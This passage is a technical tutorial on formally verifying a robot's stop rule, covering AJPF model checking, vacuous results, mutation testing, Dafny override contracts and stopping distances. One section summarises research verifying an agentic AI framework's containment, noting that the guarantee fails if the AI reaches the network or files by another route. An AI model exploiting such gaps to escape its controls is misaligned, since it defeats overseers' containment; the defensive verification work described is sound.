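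She then gives AJPF a false property about the same program, that the agent with the flag eventually believes it is holding the block. The automaton for the negation, that this agent never believes it is holding the block, has a single state. AJPF reports the path through program states 0 to 6 as a counterexample. In the log, the agent puts its flag down, performs another action and goes to sleep before the other agent puts the block down.

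An engineer can replay a counterexample without the model checker. AJPF records each random choice as a number, and the engineer pastes the list into a file and runs the agent normally. This works only if the environment makes its random choices through AJPF's Choice class, because AJPF does not record draws from Java's standard Random class.

### A two-rule filter worked by hand

A keynote paper by Dennis alone, also titled *Verifying autonomous systems*, illustrates the method with an agent that has two plans. It stops if it believes there is an obstacle, and it follows a path if it believes there is one. If the programmer gives path-following higher priority, the agent behaves correctly for three of the four combinations of percepts, but when there is both an obstacle and a path, it follows the path instead of stopping. Dennis writes that errors of this kind, where the program mishandles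 simultaneous events, are typical of those the approach detects.

The inspection robot's two rules, to stop near an obstacle and to leave an area of high radiation, can fail even when their priority is right. Suppose the programmer has settled the clash between them in favour of stopping, by putting a guard on the radiation plan:

```
+too_close: {True} <-
    stop_moving;

+radiation_high: {~B too_close} <-
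    find_exit,
    turn_to_exit,
    drive_to_exit;
```

For a check by hand, we assume that the agent alternates between its intentions and drops any event to which no plan applies, and that the environment draws a fresh combination of percepts before each cycle. The first cycle then has four cases.

| too_close | radiation_high | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | Nothing |
| yes | no | Stops |
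| no | yes | Starts the exit plan with find_exit |
| yes | yes | Stops; the guard rules out the exit plan |

All four decisions are correct, but checking them is not enough to approve the program because a filter runs for many cycles. There are 16 sequences of percepts for two cycles and 4ᵏ for k cycles. In the sequence below, radiation_high arrives alone and too_close follows one cycle later.

| Cycle | Beliefs | Deeds still to do | Deed carried out |
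|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | radiation_high | find_exit, turn_to_exit, drive_to_exit | find_exit |
| 2 | radiation_high, too_close | turn_to_exit, drive_to_exit; stop_moving | stop_moving |
| 3 | radiation_high, too_close | turn_to_exit, drive_to_exit | turn_to_exit |
| 4 | radiation_high, too_close | drive_to_exit | drive_to_exit |
| 5 onwards | radiation_high, too_close | none | none |

The robot stops for the obstacle and then drives off with the obstacle still in front of it. The guard was true when the agent selected the exit plan, and the agent never tested it again. If the agent had taken turn_to_exit before stop_moving, the run would still have ended with drive_to_exit.

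The following formula catches the fault:

```
[] (B(filter, too_close) ->
      <> (D(filter, stop_moving) || ~B(filter, too_close)))
```

Whenever the agent believes that an obstacle is too close, eventually its latest action must be a stop or it must no longer hold that belief. The run above violates this property from cycle 3 onwards, because too_close persists and the latest action is never a stop again. A formula that checked the stopped belief instead could miss the fault, because if the stop plan also recorded that belief, as the Safe-ROS plan does, the agent would still believe it had stopped while it drove.

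One repair is to hand the whole exit manoeuvre to the robot's controller as a single action, leave_area, which a later stop cancels:

```
+too_close: {True} <- stop_moving;
+radiation_high: {~B too_close} <- leave_area;
```

The agent now tests the guard and acts in the same cycle, so it never starts to leave while it believes too_close. Each new obstacle also leads to a stop, so the formula holds.

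The engineer then has to re-check everything else the filter should do, including that the robot leaves when it can:

```
[] (B(filter, radiation_high) ->
      <> (D(filter, leave_area) || B(filter, too_close)
          || ~B(filter, radiation_high)))
```

The repaired program fails this check. Suppose both percepts arrive together. The agent stops, and it drops the radiation event because the guard is false. Someone then moves the obstacle away while the radiation stays high. Since radiation_high is already a belief, no new event triggers the plan, and the robot stands in the radiation for good. It needs a third plan, which starts when the belief too_close disappears:

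```
-too_close: {B radiation_high, ~B too_close} <- leave_area;
```

The condition `~B too_close` is needed because another obstacle may arrive before the agent handles the event. Without the condition, the robot would then set off while it believed that an obstacle was close. With all three plans, both formulas hold.

Safe-ROS may run into this problem as it grows. In a poster about the project, *Towards Verifiable Safety for Autonomous Robots*, Benjumea, Dennis and Farrell (2025) give returning to a door as an example of the richer behaviour they want to add. Driving to a door takes several steps, and a stop rule would have to be able to interrupt them safely at any point.

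### What the Safe-ROS check establishes

Benjumea and colleagues report that if their agent believes too_close, it eventually believes stopped. Their paper prints part of the verification environment used to check this property. The printed method randomly returns either an empty set of percepts or a set containing only stopped, so it never adds too_close.

The agent has no initial beliefs, so too_close has to come from the environment. If nothing supplies it, the agent never believes too_close and its plan never runs. The property then holds vacuously on every run, because its condition is always false. It would also hold for an agent with no plans.

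Benjumea and colleagues label the listing a code snippet, so the full environment may well supply too_close in another method. The paper doesn't report how many states AJPF explored, which would have given some indication, because an agent that never receives too_close has very few states.

Suppose that the full environment does supply too_close at random. The formula still has a weakness, because the plan itself adds the belief stopped. Two small changes to the program bring this out. One version of the plan omits the action stop_moving, and another omits the step +stopped. The table compares the published formula with one about the action:

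```
[] (B(agilex_agent, too_close) -> <> D(agilex_agent, stop_moving))
```

| Steps in the plan | Does the agent request a stop? | Formula about the belief stopped | Formula about the action stop_moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop_moving, +stopped | Yes | Holds | Holds |
| +stopped | No | Holds | Fails |
| stop_moving | Yes | Fails | Holds |

If stop_moving is removed from the program, the agent records that it has stopped, but the robot keeps moving. The published formula still holds, even though this program is dangerous. If +stopped is removed instead, the agent still requests a stop every time it should, but the formula fails. The belief that the robot has stopped could then come only from the environment, and AJPF explores the run in which the random draw never supplies it.

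The published check would give the same result if the stop_moving step were missing from the Safe-ROS agent's plan, so it is no evidence that the agent requests a stop. This does not mean that the agent is faulty, because its plan is short enough to read and does include stop_moving.

The formula about the action tests only the first obstacle. The agent's only action is to issue a stop, so once it has done so, `D(agilex_agent, stop_moving)` remains true for the rest of the run. If the agent also sent a release message when an obstacle cleared, that message would become its latest action, and the formula would test each new obstacle.

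### Testing the check itself

Problems like these are easy to find, because the engineer can use AJPF to test the check as well as the agent. To learn whether a situation can arise, the engineer has AJPF try to prove that it never does. The attempt should fail, and the counterexample is a run that reaches the situation. Four such attempts are useful for a stop rule.

1. `[] ~B(filter, too_close)` says that the agent never believes an obstacle is close. If AJPF finds no errors, the stop rule never fires and any result about it is vacuous.
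2. `[] ~D(filter, stop_moving)` says that the agent never issues a stop.
3. `[] (~B(filter, too_close) || ~B(filter, radiation_high))` says that the two hazards never occur together. A pass means that the check has left out the case in which the rules conflict.
4. `[] (~B(filter, too_close) || [] (B(filter, too_close) || [] ~B(filter, too_close)))` says that once an obstacle has cleared, no obstacle ever comes close again. A pass means that the check covers at most one obstacle per run.

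The first formula would pass when checked against the printed part of the Safe-ROS environment, which would show that the percept is missing. The engineer would need to write one line in the property file.

Checking reachability alone would not reveal that the published formula ignores the stop action. To detect this, the engineer deliberately introduces faults into the program and checks whether the verdict changes. Programmers use the same method, called mutation testing, to judge test suites. The engineer could try the following faults on the two filters in this section.

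| Deliberate fault | Result if the check is sound |
|---|---|
| Delete stop_moving from the stop plan | The formula about stopping fails |
| Misspell the trigger too_close in the agent program | The formula about stopping fails |
| Remove `~B too_close` from the plan that starts with high radiation | The formula about stopping fails |
| Remove the plan that starts when an obstacle clears | The formula about leaving fails |
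| Remove too_close from the verification environment | `[] ~B(filter, too_close)` passes |

If a damaged program still passes, the engineer has to find out why. The deleted step may only have recorded something without affecting the formula, as +stopped does for the formula about the action. Otherwise a property is missing. Misspelt names belong on the list because the percept's name appears separately in the environment, the agent program and the formula, and a mismatch can leave a plan that never runs or a condition that is never true.

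Benjumea and colleagues intend to use fault injection in later evaluations of the system. Introducing a fault into a copy of a one-plan agent and rerunning AJPF takes much less work and needs no robot.

### What the environment may assume

In her keynote paper, Dennis calls a verification environment unstructured if every percept comes and goes at random. Such an environment assumes nothing about how the world behaves or what the agent's actions achieve, so an obstacle may vanish without cause or stay for ever. This creates a large number of runs to check, which engineers often reduce by ruling out combinations of percepts that they consider impossible.

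Her example is a cruise control with four percepts: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. An unstructured environment can supply any of the 16 combinations each time the car acts. In the structured environment, the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe. If these assumptions apply at each moment, ten combinations remain.

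The property was that once the car has believed it is safe to accelerate, it will always eventually believe either that it is safe to accelerate or that it is braking. The first condition excludes runs in which the car never believes it is safe, because the braking plan starts only when that belief disappears. AJPF explored 4,906 states in 32 minutes and 17 seconds with the unstructured environment, and 1,677 states in 8 minutes and 22 seconds with the structured one.

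*Verifying autonomous systems* also shows that an assumption that simplifies checking can hide a fault. The original program could override a driver who tried to accelerate when it was unsafe. The researchers removed this safeguard and checked the program again. The property failed in the unstructured environment but still held in the structured one, which assumed that drivers never accelerate unsafely and so excluded the runs in which the safeguard mattered. An engineer who relies on such an assumption needs a runtime monitor to check it on the working system.

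A small filter rarely needs these savings, so the engineer can leave its environment unstructured. Assumptions are also useful when a formula fails only on a run that nobody considers possible, such as one in which a robot drives forever without getting nearer to its destination. Dennis and colleagues would state such an assumption as an explicit premise, outside the environment.

Dinh and Holvoet, in *A framework for verifying autonomous robotic agents against environment assumptions*, take this further. They write the assumptions as temporal formulas and have another model checker, nuXmv, prove

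assumptions ⇒ property.

Dinh and Holvoet also check the code that turns measurements into symbols. In their pylon-inspection drone, a small state machine converts the battery level into ok, low or critical, and the model checker examines that machine together with the decisions. In Safe-ROS, the same approach would include the comparison with 0.05 in the check. Dinh and Holvoet derived some of their assumptions from what they knew of the drone and others from counterexamples. For example, they assume that the drone's altitude rises whenever it executes its take-off action, and that it reaches the ground only by executing its landing action.

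This approach loses some of AJPF's strengths. The engineer has to express the decision logic in nuXmv's language, so the checker no longer runs the program itself. Also, because measurements have infinitely many possible values, nuXmv searches for counterexamples only up to a bounded length and may miss a longer one. Dinh and Holvoet get a complete check by approximating the measurements with whole numbers in a fixed range, which makes the model somewhat less realistic.

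Explicit assumptions can also make a result vacuous if they contradict each other. An engineer can test for a total contradiction by having the tool try to prove a false statement from the assumptions. Partial contradictions are harder to notice. Suppose altitude can only take values from 0 to 100, and the drone is still executing its take-off action at 100. The assumption that take-off raises altitude then requires a rise to 101, which is outside the range, so the check ignores every run that reaches this point. The reachability checks above can still detect partial contradictions if they include the assumptions as a premise.

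### Cost, and exporting the model

AJPF needs a lot of computation for each state, because each one is a snapshot of a whole Java program running an interpreter. In a run that Dennis's manual dates to March 2023, AJPF checked a two-agent rescue example with 2,055 states in 14 seconds, executing about 117 million Java instructions, or roughly 57,000 per state. A March 2019 run on the example with the block and the flag took 5 seconds for 31 states. These timings are years old and come from different programs, so they do not predict how long a new check will take. They do suggest that AJPF can readily check a filter with a few plans and percepts, although the cruise control took half an hour with only four percepts.

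A search can run forever if events can arrive faster than the agent deals with them, because the agent's list of intentions then grows without limit and the program has infinitely many states. Dennis advises users to watch the search depth that AJPF prints and to consider stopping the run if the depth becomes very large for no apparent reason.

AJPF can also build the model and export it for another tool to check. It explores the program as usual, but without a property automaton, and writes out a graph of numbered states. Each state includes the truth values of the statements that the engineer has listed in the property file. The other tool has no other information about the agent, so it cannot check properties about obstacles if the list omits too_close.

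AJPF's model can be converted for use in other model checkers, such as SPIN, which is widely used and has been in development since the 1980s. SPIN has faster algorithms than AJPF and can handle some formulas that AJPF cannot. But the overall gain in speed is often small, because AJPF spends most of its time building the model, and converting it for SPIN takes time too.

AJPF can export a model to Prism, a probabilistic model checker, with a probability marked on each branch. Prism then calculates how likely a property is to hold. Dennis's example is a robot that searches a grid of nine squares for a person who is in one of three squares, with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. For a stop rule, the environment model could omit too_close in a certain fraction of the cycles in which an obstacle is present, to represent a LiDAR that sometimes misses thin objects. Prism could then calculate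 the probability that the agent requests a stop within, for example, five steps of the obstacle's arrival. The miss rate would have to come from sensor tests, and converting program steps to milliseconds would require a timed model.

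## Proving the override code by deductive verification

When the agent requests a stop, the override node must carry it out. Model checking worked for the agent because its inputs were a few yes-or-no percepts. The override node also handles velocity commands, which have far too many possible values to check one by one, so it needs deductive verification.

### Contracts and proof obligations

In Dafny, a programmer writes a method's contract as clauses between its name and its body. Loops have their own clauses.

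| Clause | Usual name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `requires` | Precondition | What must be true when other code calls the method |
| `ensures` | Postcondition | What must be true when the method returns |
| `modifies` | Frame condition | Which existing objects the method may change; all others stay as they were |
| `invariant` | Loop invariant | What is true before and after every pass through a loop |
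| `decreases` | Termination measure | A quantity that shrinks with every pass, so that the loop must end |

An object can have an invariant too, which is a statement about its stored values that is true whenever none of its methods is running. The Dafny reference manual describes the usual way to write one, which is to define a predicate called `Valid()` and include it in the methods' preconditions and postconditions. The compiler leaves specifications out of the executable program, so they don't slow the robot down.

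*Software Specification*, a university course on Dafny, has an exercise that shows how a contract becomes something to prove. *Software Specification* gives students a method that takes two integers, x and y, and returns more = x + y and less = x − y. Its postconditions are less < x and x < more. To check them, replace each result with the expression that the body assigns to it:

x − y < x and x < x + y.

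The method's two proof obligations both reduce to y > 0. The contract does not require this, so the obligations fail, for example when y = 0. Adding `requires y > 0` makes them provable, but every caller must then prove that it passes a positive y.

Dafny does this substitution automatically. It translates the program into Boogie, a language designed for verification tools, and Boogie generates the obligations. Z3, an automatic theorem prover, then searches for values that would make an obligation false. If Z3 proves that there are none, the obligation holds. If it finds some or can't decide, Dafny marks an error in the program text. Correct code can therefore produce an error when Z3 fails to find an existing proof.

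Dafny checks methods one at a time. Where one method calls another, it relies on the called method's contract and ignores its body.

### The Safe-ROS obligations by hand

Benjumea and colleagues' Dafny model of the override stores one yes-or-no value, `stop_requested`. ROS runs code called a callback whenever a message arrives on a topic. The model has a constructor that sets up the object and a method for each of the node's two callbacks.

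| Method | What the body does | Postconditions |
|---|---|---|
| Constructor | Sets `stop_requested` to false | `stop_requested` is false |
| `stop_callback(msg)` | Sets `stop_requested` to `msg` | `stop_requested` equals `msg` |
| `cmd_vel_callback(msg)` | Returns zero velocity if `stop_requested` is true, and `msg` otherwise | If `stop_requested`, the output is zero; if not, the output is `msg` |

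Benjumea and colleagues report that Dafny verified all three methods automatically. The proofs are short enough to do by hand.

For the constructor, substituting the assigned value into the postcondition gives false = false. For `stop_callback`, it gives msg = msg, which is true for both possible messages. The velocity callback has two branches and two postconditions, so its proof has four cases.

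| `stop_requested` | Output | "If a stop is requested, the output is zero" | "If no stop is requested, the output is msg" |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | zero | zero = zero | Nothing to prove |
| false | `msg` | Nothing to prove | msg = msg |

The frame condition matters more than this table suggests. Dafny evaluates a postcondition after the method has run, so `stop_requested` there means its final value. Suppose the velocity callback could change the object, and a programmer gave it this body:

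```
stop_requested := false;
out := msg;
```

Both postconditions would hold on every call, because no stop would be requested by the time the method returned, but this override would ignore every stop. The published contract prevents this because `cmd_vel_callback` has no `modifies` clause, so Dafny rejects any body that changes the flag. `stop_callback` has a `modifies` clause because it needs to change the flag.

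None of the three methods has a precondition. The variable `msg` in the velocity callback can be any command that the model can represent, and the proof does not refer to move_base. The result would therefore still hold with a new planner, a faulty one, or one that an attacker controlled.

Each contract covers a single call, but a short induction extends the result to whole runs. The flag starts as false, and only `stop_callback` changes it, so it always equals the latest stop message, or false if none has arrived. For every velocity command, the model therefore outputs zero if the latest stop message was true and the unchanged command otherwise.

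The forwarding postcondition is the transparency property, which rules out an override that always returns zero. *MAGS* (2026), which describes a pipeline for attaching formal safety guarantees to generated programs, shows that verified programs can lose their function in practice. In its test on robot policies, all 20 verified policies passed independent checks for collisions and for leaving the permitted area, but none kept its intended function, which meant passing ten further tests both before and after verification. When simple conditions for success were added, 11 policies kept their function and all 20 were still safe. An override is easier to specify than a policy because, when no stop is in force, it only has to copy the command.

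### Differences between the model and the node

The robot runs a Python program, not the Dafny model, so the proof applies to the robot only if the program behaves like the model. Benjumea and colleagues modelled the node's core logic and left out its ROS publishers and subscribers. Their project has a public code repository, and anyone who relies on the proof should compare the program with the model line by line. The paper's description of the node gives some idea of what to look for.

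No tool connects the two texts. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) has the same gap in the opposite direction, since an engineer must reimplement its verified Dafny agent by hand as a ROS node. Compiling the model would avoid most of this work, leaving only the code that converts ROS messages and calls the compiled methods to be written by hand. Dafny's compiler can produce code in several languages, and Moon and Varshney (2026) used it to produce Python in *Containment Verification*.

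The model's velocity command consists of three integers, but a ROS velocity command has six floating-point numbers, three for motion along the axes and three for rotation about them. If the Python node set only the three linear speeds to zero, the robot would stop driving forward but might keep turning, and this mistake wouldn't show up in a model with three numbers. The difference between integers and floating-point numbers matters less here, because the override only copies commands or replaces them with zeros. A filter that scaled speeds down would need a proof that took rounding into account. Floating-point arithmetic also has a "not a number" value, which the integer model lacks. The forwarding rule would pass this value on to the motors.

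A more serious difference is that Benjumea and colleagues describe the verified property as covering "current and new velocity commands", but the proof covers only new ones. In the model, `stop_callback` sets the flag and outputs nothing, so a zero command goes out only when another velocity command arrives. Suppose move_base sends a command to drive at half a metre per second, the override forwards it, the agent requests a stop, and move_base then hangs. The velocity callback never runs again, and the last command the motors received was to drive. While move_base is working, the next command should arrive soon, so the problem arises mainly when the planner fails, which is one of the situations a safety filter is meant to handle.

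The robot's next action depends on the software in its base. Divekar (2016) asked on a ROS forum when a robot should stop, and another user answered that most robots stop after a timeout once commands cease. An engineer would have to confirm this for the robot in question. The override can also avoid the problem by sending a zero-velocity command itself. *Source code for stop_base.controller_node* (O'Quin, 2015) contains an older Python node for the same purpose that does this. When asked to stop, the node immediately sends a zero-velocity command and replaces every later command until it returns to its running state.

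The paper's text and the model also differ on how a stop ends. Benjumea and colleagues write that normal forwarding resumes when no new stop signals arrive, but in the model only an explicit false message clears the flag. The Java code printed in the paper publishes true and never false. If the Python node works like the model, and no other code sends false, then the first stop is permanent. If it works as the text describes, it must contain a timer or some other rule that nobody modelled or proved. That rule could be dangerous, because the agent may send only one stop signal per obstacle.

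The last difference is concurrency. Dafny is a sequential language, and the model assumes that one callback finishes before another begins, but in rospy, the Python library for ROS, callbacks for different topics can run in separate threads. The velocity callback might read the flag while it is still false, pause while the other callback sets it to true, and then forward the old command. In the model as written, the next command would correct this. In a node that also sends zero on request, the old command could come out after the zero and be the last one the motors receive. O'Quin prevents this with a lock that lets only one callback run at a time.

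### A stronger contract

The design below closes most of these gaps. At regular intervals, the filter reports true if it believes there is danger and false if it doesn't, so each report also serves as a heartbeat. Stops are latched, so only an explicit release lifts them. If the latest report is too old, the override stops the robot.

```
datatype Twist = Twist(lx: real, ly: real, lz: real,
                       ax: real, ay: real, az: real)

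function Zero(): Twist { Twist(0.0, 0.0, 0.0, 0.0, 0.0, 0.0) }

class Override {
  const limit: int := 200  // greatest age of a report, in ms
  var danger: bool         // content of the latest report
  var seen: int            // when it arrived, in ms
  var held: bool           // is a stop in force?

  predicate Valid() reads this { danger ==> held }
  predicate Recent(now: int) reads this
  { 0 <= now - seen <= limit }

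  constructor (now: int)
    ensures Valid() && held
  { danger, seen, held := true, now, true; }

  method Report(d: bool, now: int) returns (out: seq<Twist>)
    requires Valid()
    modifies this
    ensures Valid() && danger == d && seen == now
    ensures held == (old(held) || d)
    ensures out == (if d then [Zero()] else [])
  {
    danger, seen, held := d, now, held || d;
    out := if d then [Zero()] else [];
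  }

  method Command(msg: Twist, now: int) returns (out: Twist)
    requires Valid()
    modifies this`held
    ensures Valid() && held == (old(held) || !Recent(now))
    ensures out == (if held then Zero() else msg)
  {
    held := held || !Recent(now);
    out := if held then Zero() else msg;
  }

  method Tick(now: int) returns (out: seq<Twist>)
    requires Valid()
    modifies this`held
    ensures Valid() && held == (old(held) || !Recent(now))
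    ensures out == (if held then [Zero()] else [])
  {
    held := held || !Recent(now);
    out := if held then [Zero()] else [];
  }
}
```

A thin Python layer would call `Report` when the filter sends a message, `Command` when move_base does, and `Tick` at short intervals from a timer. It would take a lock before each call and release it after publishing whatever the method returned. `Report` and `Tick` return lists because there is sometimes nothing to send.

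A report of danger now produces a zero command without waiting for the planner. `Tick` covers the case where both the filter and the planner stop sending messages. The override starts with a stop in force, so the robot can't move until the filter has sent an all-clear. `old(held)` means the value of `held` before the call. The clause ``modifies this`held`` lets a method change only that field, so a velocity command can't make a stale report look fresh.

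The invariant, danger ⇒ held, is that a stop is in force whenever the latest report was of danger. The constructor establishes the invariant and every method preserves it, so it holds between any two calls. Together with the contract for `Command`, this means that after a report of danger, no command from the planner reaches the motors until a new report withdraws the danger report and someone releases the stop.

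### An obligation that fails

The class still needs a method for releasing the stop. An obvious first attempt simply clears the flag:

```
method Release(now: int)
  requires Valid()
  modifies this`held
  ensures Valid()
{
  held := false;
}
```

Dafny has to prove that the invariant still holds at the end. Substituting the new value of `held` gives

(danger ⇒ held) ⇒ (danger ⇒ false).

This is false when `danger` and `held` are both true, so Dafny would report that the postcondition might not hold. This case occurs when an operator presses the release button while a barrel is still in front of the robot.

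Adding `requires !danger` would remove the error, but it would be the wrong fix because nothing would prove that the danger had passed. The caller must satisfy a precondition, and here the caller is the Python button handler, which Dafny doesn't verify. `requires Valid()` doesn't have this problem, because every method leaves the invariant true for the next call, as long as the Python layer never changes the fields directly.

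The method should check the condition itself:

```
method Release(now: int)
  requires Valid()
  modifies this`held
  ensures Valid() && held == (danger || !Recent(now))
{
  held := danger || !Recent(now);
}
```

The obligation for the invariant is now

(danger ⇒ held) ⇒ (danger ⇒ (danger ∨ ¬Recent(now))),

which is always true. Pressing the button near an obstacle, or after the filter has died, has no effect.

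A contract this strict might also prevent the robot from ever moving. Dafny can rule that out with a small test method, which it verifies without running it:

```
method CanMove(m: Twist)
{
  var f := new Override(0);
  var r := f.Report(false, 10);
  f.Release(20);
  var out := f.Command(m, 30);
  assert out == m;
}
```

After an all-clear and a release, every command m passes unchanged. Dafny uses only the contracts of the methods that `CanMove` calls, so the assertion is evidence about the contract itself.

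Latching can leave this robot stuck. If it stops five centimetres from a fixed barrel, the danger persists, and it can't drive away until somebody moves the robot or the barrel. Letting it reverse would require another clause, with its own proof, and a sensor that covers the space behind it. Stopping abruptly may also be wrong for some machines. A comment in O'Quin's code notes that some robots might benefit from slowing down gradually.

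The contract also leaves timing to other methods. The 200-millisecond limit is only an example, and a real one has to be calculated from the stopping distance. Dafny doesn't prove that the timer calls `Tick` on schedule, and if the override itself crashes, only a timeout in the robot's base can stop the motors. A report that has just arrived may also contain old information. *Stop “Ghost Commands” on Bad Wi-Fi*, a forum post about robots on unreliable wireless links, points out that a heartbeat can show whether messages are still arriving but usually not whether a command still makes sense for the robot's current motion. The class above would treat an all-clear as new even if it had spent three seconds in a queue, because `seen` records when it arrived. Recording when the sender created it would fix this, provided the sender's and receiver's clocks agree.

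### A controller that may do anything

The velocity callback's proof assumes that the main controller may issue any command. Moon and Varshney make the same assumption about a language model in their verification of PocketFlow, a minimalist agentic framework. An agentic framework is software that carries out the actions a language model chooses, such as reading a file or calling a tool. Moon and Varshney write that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first deductive verification of such a framework.

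In the Dafny program, the AI is a method without a body that returns a value of type `Action`. The program specifies nothing else about this value, so the proof has to work for every action of that type. Verification researchers call this "havoc". The proof therefore doesn't depend on the AI's training, intelligence or intentions, just as the Safe-ROS proof doesn't depend on how move_base plans a path.

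Their theorem concerns steps in which the framework is in state s, receives action a, emits an external event e and moves to state s′. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) defines which steps are acceptable. There are two models of the framework, an abstract one M and a more detailed one I, each with its own version of the policy. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- Every step of M satisfies its policy, whatever sequence of actions the AI produces.
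- I refines M. Their initial states correspond, and for every step of I there is a matching step of M with the same action, a corresponding event and a corresponding final state. If the step of M satisfies M's policy, then the matching step of I satisfies I's policy.

Under the two assumptions, every step of I satisfies its policy, whatever the AI does. The proof takes any run of I and builds, step by step, a run of M with the same actions. Each step of M is acceptable by the first assumption, so each step of I is acceptable by the second. Dafny checked the theorem and, for PocketFlow, both assumptions.

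The Safe-ROS override fits the same pattern without the second model. The action is the planner's command, the event is the command sent to the motors, and the policy is that the event must be zero if a stop is in force and equal to the action otherwise.

PocketFlow's policy allows the agent to read files only inside a designated workspace, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps. Moon and Varshney compiled the verified program to Python and tested it with both permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events.

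The theorem applies to a deployed system only under a further assumption, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. Everything the AI can do to the outside world must pass through the verified interface and appear in the model as an event. The theorem gives no protection if the AI can reach the network or the file system by another route. Moon and Varshney also exclude concurrency, timing, hardware faults and bugs in Python or the operating system, and they recommend running the framework inside a sandbox. The policy can't cover whether the AI's statements are true, because it refers only to actions, events and states. Its value also depends on how narrow the actions are, since approving an action such as "run any shell command" allows almost anything.

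The corresponding assumption for Safe-ROS is that only the override can send commands to the motors. ROS doesn't enforce this by default. Any node that publishes directly to the motors' command topic will bypass the override, even though the Dafny proof remains valid.

Moon and Varshney also found a vacuous result of the kind that can affect a model-checked agent. They used language models to write the specifications and proofs, with and without access to the framework's code. One of their two test programs retrieves documents from an approved list, but the specification template had fields only for files and tools. Without access to the code, the language model recorded documents as tool calls, so the rule about approved tools covered them. With access, it distinguished documents from tools and left the list of tool calls empty. "Every tool call is on the approved list" was then true because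 there were no tool calls, and nothing restricted the documents. Both versions passed all the automated checks on the specification, including one designed to detect vacuity. A test method like `CanMove`, which forces a permitted event to occur and looks for it in the record, would have exposed the empty list.

### Proofs in Isabelle

Someone who accepts a Dafny proof trusts Dafny's translation, Boogie and Z3, which are all large programs. Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant for higher-order logic, requires less trust. *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* (2025) explains that Isabelle constructs every theorem with a fixed set of inference rules from a small kernel of trusted axioms. A mistake in the software that searches for a proof therefore can't produce a false theorem. Isabelle can also generate code in languages such as OCaml, Haskell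 and Scala from the functions it has verified, but anyone who relies on that code must also trust the generator.

Isabelle can be used instead of AJPF to verify the agent, as well as instead of Dafny to verify the override. Deductive proofs about agent programs require proof rules for the programming language. In *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues provide such rules for GOAL, a language in which agents have explicit beliefs and goals, and use them to prove an example program correct. Once rules like these are encoded in Isabelle, it can check each step of a proof about an agent. Unlike a model checker, it can handle agents with infinitely many possible states, such as one that stores measured distances as beliefs. However, the engineer has to find more of the proof by hand, and for an agent with one plan and one percept, this approach has little advantage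 over an exhaustive search.

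## Proving that the robot stops soon enough

Suppose the Safe-ROS robot drives towards a barrel at half a metre per second and starts to brake 0.1 seconds after the gap shrinks to five centimetres. It travels five centimetres in that time, so it hits the barrel before it has slowed down. The software has still worked correctly, because the agent believed too_close and requested a stop, and the override replaced the next command with zero. The model-checking result and the Dafny proof both hold on this run, since neither covers speed, time or distance.

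### How much room a stop needs

A stop has two phases. While the filter reacts, the robot continues at speed v for the reaction time T and covers vT. The brakes then slow it at a rate b, so it comes to rest after v/b seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, which gives a braking distance of v²/(2b). In total, the robot needs

d = vT + v²/(2b).

With an assumed braking rate of 2 m/s², this gives the following distances.

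| Speed | Room needed if T = 0.1 s | Room needed if T = 0.2 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s | 3 cm | 5 cm |
| 0.5 m/s | 11.3 cm | 16.3 cm |
| 1 m/s | 35 cm | 45 cm |
| 2 m/s | 120 cm | 140 cm |

Solving the equation for speed shows how fast the robot may go with a given threshold d:

v = −bT + √(b²T² + 2bd).

Five centimetres is enough stopping distance only below about 0.29 m/s if the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react, and only up to 0.2 m/s if it takes 0.2 seconds. Benjumea and colleagues report that in the laboratory their robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold, but they don't give its speed, reaction time or braking rate in those tests. The tests therefore don't show how fast the robot can safely go.

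The v in this calculation has to be the highest speed at which the robot could approach an obstacle. It can't be a speed limit configured in move_base, because move_base is unverified. The engineer must either use the top speed in the manufacturer's manual, or have the override cap the speeds it forwards and prove that cap as another clause of the override's contract.

Every LiDAR has a minimum range, listed in its manual, below which its readings are unreliable or missing. If that range is more than five centimetres, the LiDAR may miss an obstacle inside the filter's threshold. LiDAR distances are also measured from the sensor rather than the robot's front edge, and the printed Java code compares the smallest distance in the scan directly with 0.05. If the sensor sat 30 centimetres behind the front edge and no other code corrected for this, the reading would be 30 centimetres when the robot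 hit a barrel head-on, and the filter would not have requested a stop. To request one five centimetres before contact, the filter would need a threshold of 35 centimetres.

A large fixed threshold makes inspection difficult, because a robot that always stops 45 centimetres from a barrel can't examine it closely. The filter could instead calculate the threshold from the current speed. At 0.1 m/s, a robot with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds needs a threshold of only 2.25 centimetres. This requires a trustworthy speed reading, but the Safe-ROS navigation software estimates the robot's motion from the same laser scans that it uses to find obstacles, so one LiDAR fault could corrupt both the speed and the distance to obstacles.

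### Bounding the reaction time

The AJPF result gives no value for T, because it only establishes that the agent stops "eventually". A timed automaton, which is a finite-state machine with clocks that all advance at the same rate, can supply one. A transition may require a clock to have reached some value and may reset it to zero, and a state may limit how long the machine can stay there. Clocks take infinitely many values, but a model checker such as Uppaal can group those that allow the same future behaviour, which leaves finitely many cases to check.

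A timed model of the stop rule might contain these parts. The delays are invented, and an engineer would have to measure or derive the real ones.

| Part | What it does | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | Publishes a scan every 100 ms | 100 ms |
| Java program and agent | Turn a scan into a stop message | 40 ms |
| Bridge | Delivers the message | 20 ms |
| Override | Sends the zero command | 10 ms |
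| Motors | Begin to brake | 30 ms |

The first row is easy to forget. If an obstacle crosses the threshold just after a scan, the filter can't detect it until the next scan.

To check the whole chain, the engineer adds an observer, a small automaton that starts a clock x when the gap falls below the threshold and leaves its waiting state when the brakes take hold. The property is

A□ (observer.waiting → x ≤ 200),

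where A□ means "at every moment of every run". For a simple chain the answer is just the sum of the delays, so the engineer could do without a model checker. The model becomes useful when messages can queue or get lost. If the bridge may drop the stop message, Uppaal will find a run in which x passes 200 while the robot keeps moving.

An override that stops the robot when reports from the filter cease would put a bound on the delay again. The stopping-distance equation shows how long it may wait:

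T ≤ d/v − v/(2b).

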